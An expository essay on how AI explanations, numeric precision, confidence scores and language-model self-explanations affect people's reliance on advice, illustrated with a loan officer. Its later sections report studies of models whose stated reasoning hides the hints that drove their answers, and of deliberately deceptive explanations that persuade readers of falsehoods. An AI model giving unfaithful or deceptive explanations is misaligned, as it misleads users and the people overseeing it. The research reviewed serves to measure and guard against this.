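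People's descriptions of the styles give some support to the idea that wrong explanations teach people false things. People who had seen wrong explanations described the styles less well than people who had seen only the advice (p = .046). They also scored lower than people who had seen correct explanations, but that difference could be due to chance (p = .104). A false reason would plausibly damage understanding more than accuracy, since a person can learn to recognise Art Deco without being able to say what distinguishes it. A loan officer who has to justify a refusal to an applicant needs understanding as well as accuracy.

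A larger study could settle whether later accuracy suffers. Researchers would need about 100 people in each group, instead of 40, to have a good chance of detecting a 9-point difference. They should also test people weeks later and on unusual cases, where a false belief about the reasons would do more damage than it does on typical buildings. This experiment took each person about 15 minutes, so it can't show the effect of reading wrong explanations every working day.

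### Which errors do harm

The most harmful errors in these experiments made right advice look wrong. They affected inspectors who could see that the marked bar was intact, and novices who could see that the photographs showed different birds. Novices suffer more because they depend more on the advice and have no good answer of their own to go back to. Experts can also be misled by explanations that contain no errors, because they recognise the facts as true and may take them as proof of a wrong conclusion. Checking explanations for mistakes would protect novices but would not stop experts from being misled in this way.

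Nearly all the errors in these studies were large. A box surrounded the wrong bar, a photograph showed another species, or a sentence described the wrong style of building. None of the studies compared an exact explanation with a close approximation, such as a debt's exact contribution of 12.4 points with an estimate of 12. They therefore support getting the main reason for a decision right, but provide no evidence that correcting an error of a fraction of a point improves people's decisions. Small errors could matter if they changed which reason came first. An officer whose software listed a harmless fact first because of sampling error might check that fact, find nothing wrong, and stop there, much as the inspectors did.

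The studies also did not isolate how people's decisions are affected by unfaithful explanations, which don't match the information the model actually used. Kayser and colleagues counted an explanation as good if it was true of the X-ray, and Morrison and colleagues counted one as correct if it fitted the species that the AI had named. An explanation could meet either standard even if the model had used quite different information. Rudin worries about such explanations, for example when a model seems to rely on age but really relies on race, or the reverse.

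According to the argument from lost trust, people who have seen a wrong explanation will reject later advice, including right advice with a correct explanation. The results were reported as averages for each kind of case, so they also don't show how one wrong explanation affected the decisions that followed it. Müller and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could check whether inspectors were more likely to reject right advice immediately after a misplaced box, and whether such rejections became more common as the session went on.

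## What precise numbers do to trust

A screen that shows a debt adding 12.37 points to the default risk is no more likely to be right than one that shows it adding 12, but people may trust it more. Designers therefore have to ask whether users should get such precise numbers, as well as whether they want them.

### Extra digits as a sign of competence

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that in conversation, listeners usually take a round number such as 50 as approximate and one such as 52 as precise. Rounding 52 to 50 is normally acceptable, but a speaker who says 52 when they only know the figure is about 50 can mislead. People have some reason to read numbers this way. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that when people estimate quantities they are unsure of, estimates with more significant figures tend to be more accurate, and the people who give them tend to be more confident.

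In 2014, Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer reported two experiments on how the precision of people's numbers affects how others judge them. In the first, 187 students read answers to ten questions and judged how confident the person answering was. Some answers were precise, such as 2,611 miles, and others were round, such as 2,600. *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, from InvestmentNews, reports that students thought the people who gave more precise answers were more confident. In the second, 163 people guessed the prices of products with suggestions from an audience, then chose who would advise them in later rounds. They preferred advisers who had suggested prices like $63 to those who had suggested prices like $60, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*.

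*When do you trust AI?* (Kim, Giroux and Lee, 2021) reports the same effect for machine advisers. In five studies, consumers trusted an AI more, and were more willing to accept its recommendations, when it gave precise figures.

A person who names a price of $63 may have some reason for the last three dollars, but a program prints as many decimal places as its designer asks for, whether or not the estimate supports them. Suppose the screen gives the new job's contribution to the default risk as 0.083, or 8.3 percentage points, and the estimate has a standard error of 0.05 because the program sampled only a few orders. The 95% range then runs from about −0.015 to 0.181, so the new job may not have raised the risk. A second run could easily give 0.03 or 0.14. The program would need to sample about 10,000 times as many orders for the third decimal place to mean much.

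Unwarranted precision can backfire on a human adviser. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* notes that people may treat precision as a sign of expertise unless it seems unjustified. Oppenheimer told InvestmentNews that a more specific claim is easier to get wrong, and that people may be more sceptical of someone who has been confidently wrong before. A program that prints too many digits in an attribution faces little of either risk, because the loan officer doesn't know the standard error and nothing that happens later will show her that the new job's true contribution was 0.12.

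### What rounding gains and loses

*Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition* (Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein, 2022) found that rounding numbers left readers better informed, even though it discards information. In the study, 1,047 people read three short news articles with two important numbers in each. About half read precise numbers, for instance that a university had offered places to 28,752 of 41,282 applicants. The others read rounded numbers, in this case 30,000 of 40,000. Everyone then had to recall the numbers and use them to estimate something new, such as the percentage of applicants who received offers.

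An answer counted as approximately correct if it was within 10% of the precise figure, even for people who had seen only the round one. Readers of round numbers met this standard in 68% of their recall attempts, compared with 49% for readers of precise numbers. For the new estimates, the rates were 60% and 27%. Rounding changed the percentage of successful applicants from about 70% to 75%, but people made much larger errors when they tried to remember and divide five-digit numbers.

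The loan officer wouldn't gain as much from rounding. She has the numbers in front of her and doesn't have to remember them, and 12.37 is easier to handle than 41,282. Nguyen and colleagues also used only six numbers, adjusted so that rounding changed none of them by more than 10%. Rounding would probably help her most when she compares several contributions in her head or recalls a case the next day.

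People don't ask for every digit when they can choose. In a survey of 72 people by Nguyen and colleagues, about 80% accepted news figures with two or three leading digits, such as "5.3 million" or "5.25 million", whatever the size of the number. In a second survey, where the same figures were written out in full, people wanted more digits for longer numbers. The number of digits people prefer therefore depends partly on how the figure is written. Their preference may also differ from what helps them, since readers in the experiment did better even with figures rounded to a single leading digit.

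A comment on *Confidence confusion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a reasonable objection to rounding. If a forecaster's best estimate is 31.5%, writing "31.5%" suggests too much confidence to most readers, while writing "30%" misstates the estimate. The comment recommends "31.5% ± 2.5%" for technical readers.

How much the second kind of misstatement matters depends on the size of the error already in the estimate. If s is the standard error and u is the step to which the program rounds, the typical error after rounding is roughly

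√(s² + u²/12)

If an estimate has a standard error of 0.05, rounding it to the nearest 0.01 leaves the typical error almost unchanged. Rounding to the nearest 0.05, a step as large as the standard error, raises the typical error by only about 4%, to 0.052. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 raises it to 0.058. The screen could show "about 0.1" instead of 0.083 with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Ranges and whether people follow the advice

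The officer can see from "about 0.1" that the number is approximate, but not how far off it might be. A range would show her, but designers may worry that it will make the system look unsure. Earlier research gives them some reason to worry, since people often assume that a more confident adviser knows more.

Gaertig and Simmons tested the worry in 12 studies with 17,615 participants, reported in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...* (2023). In most of the studies, participants forecast sports results, such as the total points two American football teams would score. They made their own forecast, then saw one from a statistical model or a human adviser. Some saw only a best guess, such as 45 points. Others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. Participants could earn money for accuracy, and in most studies they chose which forecast to submit.

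In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more when it came with an interval, though the difference was not always statistically significant. In the sports studies, they chose the advice about 3 percentage points more often. The effect is small, but it is the opposite of what designers fear. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people find an adviser who admits uncertainty more credible, and that people whose own guess falls outside the interval may take this as a sign that their guess is unreasonable.

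Participants followed advice more when it came with an interval, regardless of its quality, and some had received random forecasts that were worse than their own. Intervals thus seem to make advice slightly more persuasive without helping people tell good advice from bad. They are a safe way to be honest about uncertainty, but a bank shouldn't expect them to reduce over-reliance.

A field study gives a less tidy picture. Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, gave 51 drivers for companies such as Uber and DoorDash a tool that recommended when to work and estimated what they would earn. The drivers saw one of four versions:

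- an average for the week
- an average for each day
- a range for the week, from a bad outcome (the 10th percentile) to a good one (the 90th)
- the same range, with wording that described what "a driver" would earn on average instead of what "you" would earn.

All four also gave estimates for each hour, which the last two versions showed as ranges.

Before the drivers started using the tool, those who saw plain ranges trusted it most, at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.3 among those who saw the weekly average. The researchers had expected ranges to lower trust by drawing attention to the tool's errors. The more cautious wording brought trust back down to 3.4. After seven days of use, trust no longer clearly differed between the versions.

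Drivers who saw daily averages or cautiously worded ranges reported the least trust during the week, yet they were more likely to keep using the tool than drivers who saw the weekly average. Part of this difference may come from who dropped out, since only 33 of the 51 drivers finished and the researchers counted a missed survey as a decision not to rely on the tool. With about 13 drivers for each version, the study can't settle much, but it does show that a first impression of a range may not last once people can compare it with what they earn.

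Interviews with seven of the drivers revealed that an accurate range can still leave people with the wrong expectation, a problem that an average can't show. Three of the four who had seen ranges liked them but paid particular attention to the optimistic end. One of these three later lost trust in the tool, largely because the pessimistic figures seemed too low to be believable.

### Confidence scores

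Many systems state uncertainty as a *confidence score*, the probability that a piece of advice is right. Scores are *well calibrated* if they match the system's record, so that advice with a score of 80% is right 80% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. The loan system is right on 80% of applications, so it would be perfectly calibrated if it put "80%" on every file, but the officer wouldn't learn which advice to doubt.

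In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of chatbots, users consistently asked for a sign of how confident the system was. In the accompanying experiment, trust fell further after a wrong answer marked as high confidence than after a right answer marked as low confidence.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, studied how confidence scores affect decisions. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right on half the puzzles. The label matched the advice in eight puzzles (high confidence for right advice, low for wrong), was reversed in seven, and was medium in five.

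| Measure | Label fitted the advice | Label was the wrong way round |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after seeing the advice | 20 points (18 to 23) | 2 points (0 to 4) |
| Appropriate reliance (0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Giving up a right answer for wrong advice, relative to keeping it | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Rejecting right advice after a wrong answer, relative to accepting it | 0.54 | 6.29 |
| Rated usefulness of the advice (1 to 4) | 2.21 | 2.09 |

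The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. In the third and fourth rows, a value above 1 means people made the harmful choice more often than the helpful one. The 20-point improvement is relative to participants' own first answers, while the advantage of fitting labels over misleading ones is 18 points.

The largest effect was on right advice labeled low confidence, which people mostly rejected even though their own answer was wrong. Misleading labels caused both over-reliance and under-reliance, but under-reliance was the bigger problem. People were least likely to give up a right answer for wrong advice when the advice was labeled medium confidence (0.07).

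The experiment is a weaker test of calibration than it appears. Every participant saw a mix of fitting and misleading labels, so nobody used a consistently well-calibrated or badly calibrated system. A well-calibrated system is still wrong in a fifth of the cases where it states 80%, and Fregosi and colleagues would count each of those cases as miscalibrated. They measured how strongly people follow a label, and people followed it closely even though it was misleading almost as often as it fitted. All participants also solved the same puzzles in the same order, so differences in difficulty may account for part of the gap.

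*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared whole systems and used percentages instead of labels. In the first experiment, 126 people guessed which of three cities a photograph showed, then saw an AI's answer and its confidence. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third.

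| Average stated confidence | People who noticed it was wrong | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 12 of 42 | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (correct) | does not apply | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 11 of 42 | 70% | 7.2 points |

Most people thought the scores were about right even when they were 10 points off, and the three groups reported similar trust. But the scores still affected their behavior. By the researchers' measures, misuse of wrong advice rose from 28% to 41% when the AI was overconfident, and disuse of right advice rose from 73% to 83% when it was underconfident. With either error, people lost close to half of what they would have gained from the advice.

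In a second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people during practice whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, gave them the right answer after each photograph and summarised the AI's performance. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the miscalibration (32 of 42 people with the underconfident AI and 31 of 42 with the overconfident one), but their decisions didn't improve. People with the overconfident AI followed less wrong advice but rejected more right advice, because they began to doubt the AI's answers as well as its confidence scores. Their trust in its predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4, although it was still right 70% of the time.

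When a confidence score runs 10 points too high, it is sensible to subtract 10 points, but few people seem to do this. A bank can correct the scores before its officers see them by grouping past files by stated confidence and checking how often the advice in each group was right. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that this would work better than a warning. However, the bank needs outcomes to check the advice against, and it has none for applicants it refused.

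Some researchers have argued that accurate confidence scores aren't always best. Fregosi and colleagues cite an experiment by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) in which overstating an AI's confidence sometimes improved people's accuracy. An inflated score could help when people give good advice too little weight, because it pushes them towards that advice. But an inflated score did harm in the city experiment. A designer who inflates scores is betting that users are too sceptical, and inflated scores make things worse on files where the advice is wrong.

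Trained users react to scores in much the same way. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer care, found that clinicians trusted and agreed with the AI less, and took longer, when its confidence was low. When its confidence was high, they trusted it slightly more but performed slightly worse, probably because they relied on it too much.

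### How many digits an explanation should show

The evidence supports showing only the digits that a second run of the program would probably leave unchanged. This means rounding to a step about as large as the standard error. If the new job's contribution is 8.3 points with a standard error of 1, the screen should show 8. If the standard error is 5, it should show "about 10" or, better, a range from roughly 0 to 18.

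An exact Shapley value has no sampling error, so sampling error doesn't limit how many digits to report. The limit depends instead on what the reader needs. Two digits are enough for most purposes, and nothing suggests that a third would help a loan officer make a decision. More digits would also imply a certainty that the value doesn't have, since a different definition of the Shapley value could change even the first digit.

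A program should rank the reasons before it rounds their contributions, because rounding can make different contributions look tied. The rounded contributions may also not add up to the rounded total. Contributions of 12.4, 5.4 and 3.4 points total 21.2, but a loan officer would see 12, 5 and 3, which add up to 20, beside a total of 21. She might take this for a mistake unless a short note explains the rounding. For confidence scores, *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends using concepts people already understand, and numbers where people expect them. A loan officer probably expects numbers.

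This rule rests almost entirely on research about advice, forecasts and news. None of the experiments on digits or rounding varied how precisely an explanation stated its numbers. *Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) provides the closest evidence. It tested attributions for predictions such as a wine's quality rating, where some of the measurements were uncertain, such as an alcohol content that could be off by one percentage point. One version of the explanation showed this uncertainty on each bar of the chart. That version improved people's understanding and trust, but it took them longer to read and didn't improve their decisions.

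Another version attributed less to the uncertain measurements and more to other inputs, cutting alcohol's contribution from 2.5 to 1.3. This version did improve decisions, along with trust and confidence. People may find it easier to use an explanation that already allows for uncertainty than to allow for it themselves. But the uncertainty came from the measurements, and an officer might react differently to uncertainty from the program's own sampling.

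*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that explaining an AI's uncertainty changed neither people's confidence in their decisions nor how much they said they relied on the system. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) had 236 people estimate house prices with an AI's help. People estimated more accurately than those given no explanation only when the explanation gave ranges of values, for features such as floor area, that would have changed the prediction. Explanations with single values showed no clear benefit, but they weren't clearly worse than ranges either. The ranges describe possible differences in the house rather than possible error in the AI's calculation.

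An officer could easily confuse the two. If the screen shows that a new job added "0 to 18 points" to the risk, she may think the range describes how risky new jobs are, when it only reflects how few orders the program sampled. She might then ask the applicant for more documents, although only running the program for longer would narrow the range.

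## Whether explanations written by language models can be exact

A program that estimates a Shapley value can calculate how many digits of its estimate are reliable, but no such calculation exists for a written explanation. Suppose the bank replaces its scoring model with a *language model*, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. It reads the whole application, recommends refusal, and adds that the applicant's debts are high relative to income and that the new job makes repayment less certain. No formula defines a correct explanation of this refusal that the model's explanation could approximate.

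An exact explanation must therefore give reasons that are faithful to how the model reached its output, and each statement in it must be factually correct. The loan officer can check the statements against the file, but checking faithfulness requires tests on the model.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that explanations written by language models are faithful. They argue that a model writes its reasons by the same process that produced its answer, without access to information about how that process worked. Asking for reasons can also change the answer, so the officer may alter a decision by asking the model to explain it. A Shapley program avoids this problem because it leaves the loan model unchanged.

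### Testing the stated reasons

Most tests of faithfulness follow the same steps:

1. A researcher gives the model an application and records its recommendation and its reasons.
2. She changes one detail, such as the applicant's postcode, and runs the model again.
3. If the recommendation changes, she looks for the postcode among the original reasons.

Suppose a language model recommends refusing an applicant and cites their debts, and a researcher tests that explanation by changing only the postcode. If the recommendation changes, the explanation left out something that mattered. If it stays the same, that is weaker evidence that the explanation is complete, because the debts may have been enough for a refusal even if the postcode also counted against the applicant. The researcher also learns nothing about details she didn't think of changing.

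In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton and colleagues (2025) turn this test into a score. They estimate how much each concept in a question affects the model's answer and how often the model's explanations present it as a cause, then measure how well the two agree. This comes close to defining a quantity that a written explanation could match exactly. But the score depends on which concepts the researchers list and how they decide whether a sentence refers to one.

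A program can also search for influences that nobody thought to test. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a method for finding concepts that change a model's decisions but are mostly missing from its reasoning. Its tests covered hiring, university admissions and 2,500 artificial loan applications, and the method found several such concepts in the hiring task.

Herrewijnen and colleagues think that tests of this kind work poorly on language models. A model can give different answers to the same application on different runs, and a change in spacing or punctuation can also alter the result. If a researcher changes the postcode and the recommendation changes, one of these effects may be the cause. She can largely deal with this by running both versions many times and comparing how often each leads to refusal, though this takes more computation.

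### How faithful the reasons are

Many researchers test faithfulness with multiple-choice questions that contain a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. If the model switches to the hinted answer, its reasoning should mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested six kinds of hint on 12 *reasoning models*, which write out long working before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, the working acknowledged it in 39.7% of cases for the least faithful model and 89.9% for the most faithful. Young cites earlier tests that found rates of 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Models that don't write out such working do worse, according to *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025).

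The loan officer would probably read only the final answer, which tends to reveal much less than the model's working. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young examined 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a hint to a wrong answer, searching both the working and the final answer for words connected with the hint.

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Working and final answer | 32.4% |
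| Working only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the most faithful working of the models but was among the worst on this measure. In 92.5% of cases, the words appeared in its working but not in its final answer. The officer would have learned almost nothing about the hints from its final answers.

Searching for words is a crude method because those on Young's list include "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which could easily appear in thousands of words of working without referring to a hint. More careful methods also disagree. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall faithfulness rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

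A planted hint is also an unusual situation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead asked whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. For example, a model diagnoses a patient and explains why. A second AI, the predictor, sees the diagnosis and a description of another patient who differs in at most two features. It predicts the model's diagnosis of that patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

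(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

where A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it. If accuracy rises from 75% to 80%, the explanation has removed 5 of the 25 points of error, and the score is 20%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from medicine, business and ethics. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the most capable available at the end of 2025. Every model's explanations helped, removing between 11% and 37% of the error. Models' own explanations also helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other model was stronger. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a model has no special information about how it reached its answer.

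In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation was so misleading that all five predictors gave the wrong answer. The rate for GPT-5.2 was 7.7%. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue into four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

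Larger models may not solve the problem. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten older models to edit a text just enough to change their own classification of it. The success rate was 12 points higher for each doubling of model size. But Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among the commercial models they tested, which suggests that success stops improving beyond a certain size.

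Kalyvas and colleagues also found that a prompt can make an explanation more convincing but less faithful. When they told the models to identify the key reasons before editing, the edits matched the reasons people had marked more closely, but changed the models' answers less often. A bank that revised its prompts by asking officers which explanations sounded best could make the explanations less faithful without noticing.

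### How people respond to written reasons

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that people predicted a model's answers to altered questions more accurately, and with more confidence, after reading its explanations. The evidence is less encouraging on whether explanations help people know if a model is right.

In the largest recent study, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under the title *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people* (Columbia DBMI, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*). Each person judged 12 photographs with and without an AI that was right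 about ten of them. Everyone saw the AI's answer and confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
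| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

These figures are differences in percentage points, although the preprint and press coverage such as DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) write them as percentages. The preprint reports the rise in average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8% as 6.1%, for example. The columns are also consistent with each other only if they are read as percentage points. With ten right answers and two wrong ones, the written explanation should change accuracy by (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12, or about 7.7 points, which matches the reported change.

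Compared with the bare answer, the written explanation raised lay people's accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. At those rates, it improves their accuracy overall if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. But it does so by making people follow the AI more, so the extra errors occur when the AI is wrong and people most need their own judgement. The additional loss from wrong advice is also fairly uncertain, with an estimated range from almost nothing to 9 points.

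In this study, an image classifier made the diagnosis and a separate language model, GPT-4V, wrote reasons to fit it, so the explanations could have been faithful to how the classifier reached its diagnosis only by luck. Xu and colleagues report that the explanations rarely mentioned signs that weren't there. More often, GPT-4V applied loose criteria to unclear features, for instance by saying that the two halves of a harmless mole didn't match. A check for false statements would have missed many of these errors.

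Physicians were harder to mislead. The researchers gave 153 primary care physicians a more difficult task, naming the disease from a photograph, and wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy. But their accuracy had little room to fall, because without AI their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. More convincing evidence comes from 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did on the same task, whether it was right or wrong.

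In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article, Xu suggests that clinicians check the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while lay people may use the explanation to form an opinion. The order of events in the experiment fits this account. When physicians saw the AI's advice with a written explanation before giving their own diagnosis, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 points, although each version of the experiment had only about 19 physicians. Written explanations also raised physicians' accuracy less than the AI's answer alone did (17.7 points compared with 25.8), but the difference could be due to chance.

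Deliberately false explanations can be more persuasive than honest ones. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people rated the truth of 20 news headlines or trivia statements, saw an AI's verdict, and then revised their ratings. Some saw only the verdict, and others also read an explanation. Everyone received a mix of honest and deceptive feedback. Deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines, and reduced belief in true ones, more than a wrong verdict alone did.

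Deceptive explanations changed people's minds more than honest ones did. Part of this difference may come from what people already believed. Someone who already believes a true headline can't come to believe it much more, but a deceptive explanation can lower that belief a lot. People found explanations less credible when the reasons didn't logically support the verdict, which gave them some protection against deception. Trust in AI and a habit of careful thinking made no reliable difference.

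A deceptive explanation can also contain true statements. Danry and colleagues imagine a chatbot that blames vaccine production for the climate crisis and names two industrial processes that vaccine makers do use, lyophilisation and chromatography. The chatbot then falsely claims that these processes emit large amounts of greenhouse gas. A reader who looked up only the technical terms would be reassured.

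### Linking statements to calculations and evidence

If a sentence can't be exact as a whole, a designer can still tie parts of it to something exact. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for numbers. In its example, a chatbot analyses visits to an online shop and reports that 31.30% of users "abandon their sessions" between filling a cart and checking out. The sentence doesn't make clear whether the percentage is of all visitors or only of those who filled a cart.

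Law and colleagues' system stores each step of the analysis in a table and links every claim in the answer to the cells behind it. When a reader moves the cursor over the 31.3% figure, a panel shows that 67.3% of South African visitors on mobile phones put something in a cart and 36% checked out. The remaining 31.3% of all those visitors filled a cart but left without checking out. Among only the visitors who filled a cart, the share who left is 31.3 / 67.3, or about 47%. A manager who mistook 31.3% for this share would have underestimated the problem by a third, although the number was correct.

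These links make the arithmetic and the group it refers to exact, but they don't show that the chatbot chose the right comparison or reported the most important result. In two experiments with 90 people each, Law and colleagues compared the links with the program's code and with no explanation. In one, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with links than with no explanation. In the other, which included errors, they rated incorrect claims as less accurate with links than with code or no explanation. Appropriate reliance requires this pattern, which written explanations failed to produce in the skin study. But the ratings measure what people believed, and a manager might still act on a number she rated as doubtful.

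A link to a source is the corresponding remedy for facts that come from documents. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025) in which people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations alone increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. They also made people think the answers were better and ask fewer follow-up questions. Clickable sources and noticeable inconsistencies in the response each reduced reliance on incorrect answers. Law and colleagues add that sources increased reliance on correct answers.

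A cited source gives a statement an exact origin, but the source may be wrong or may not support the statement. Readers seem to treat inconsistencies as a warning, much as clinicians treated poor heatmaps in the chest X-ray study, so a program that removed the inconsistencies without correcting the answer could do harm.

It is less clear how often people open the sources. Blanchard and colleagues point out that nearly all the research in this area measures whether people relied on an answer, and much less measures whether they doubted or checked it. People might rely less on a wrong answer because they read the source and found the error, or because the source looked unsuitable at a glance. A bank would need to know which, since only people who read the source will catch an error when the link looks respectable.

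Another option is to show the evidence itself. The similar photographs in the skin study were of real cases, so they contained no invented facts. They still misled lay people, though less than written explanations did. One likely reason is that every photograph shared the AI's diagnosis, so people saw no similar mole with the opposite one. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest having the model set out evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. This would correct the one-sidedness, but they proposed it in an opinion paper and didn't test it.

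### Putting uncertainty into words

A language model can also qualify its statements with words such as "probably" or "possibly". Like confidence scores, these words need to be well calibrated, but even then they are vague. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* cites research in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. The meaning also depends on the subject. For example, people take "possible" to mean a higher probability when it refers to deafness than to insomnia, even if both are equally common.

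Models often fail to hedge when they should. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* describes a March 2025 test in which chatbots had to identify news articles from short extracts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but hedged only 7.5% of its responses. Even if every hedge had fallen on a wrong answer, about 89% of the wrong answers would have had no hedge. In an analysis of five commercial models, stated confidence differed from accuracy by as much as 44 percentage points, and in some cases the models used confident wording more often when they were wrong.

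General warnings don't make up for this. Blanchard and colleagues report that the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. But when researchers matched the wording of each explanation to the model's internal confidence, people's own confidence came closer to the model's real accuracy. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail also helped people find its errors in three kinds of task.

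### Checking one statement at a time

Suppose the bank combines these remedies, and a program splits each explanation into statements and checks each one against the applicant's file. If each statement has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, an explanation with ten statements is entirely right only 82% of the time. To raise that to 99%, each statement must be right 99.9% of the time. The bank can achieve this for dates and sums, which a program can look up or recalculate, but it is harder for a judgement such as "the new job makes repayment less certain".

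An abductive explanation of a small model identifies input values that guarantee the model's output. An explanation written by a language model would not provide that guarantee, even if a perfect check confirmed that every statement in it was true. Ten true statements about one applicant don't determine the output of the model being explained, and that model may have used none of them.

The bank could also test the model's behaviour. If the stated reasons are debts above 45% of income and less than six months in the job, a program can estimate the rule precision of those two conditions with random applicants, as it would for a smaller model. An estimate within 5 points requires 738 runs per file. Few banks would pay for that on every file, but they could do it for a sample.

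The result would be a rate, not a proof. Someone also has to turn phrases such as "high debts" into conditions with definite limits, and the test then applies to those conditions instead of the original sentence. A more basic obstacle is that a language model may sometimes approve and sometimes refuse the same application. No set of inputs, not even the complete file, can then guarantee its output, so the model has no abductive explanations, however much computing the bank pays for.

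Checking each statement can meet the demand for exact explanations when a small model makes the decision and the language model only puts a computed explanation into words. Each sentence can then be checked against that explanation or the small model itself. Herrewijnen and colleagues favour this use of language models, but warn that the text can omit parts of the original explanation, read too much into it, or invent causes. For example, a language model might turn "income and a clean record guarantee approval" into "the clean record was essential", which is false if the applicant's collateral would have secured approval without it. A program that can query the small model would catch the mistake by changing the record and finding that the model still approves the loan.
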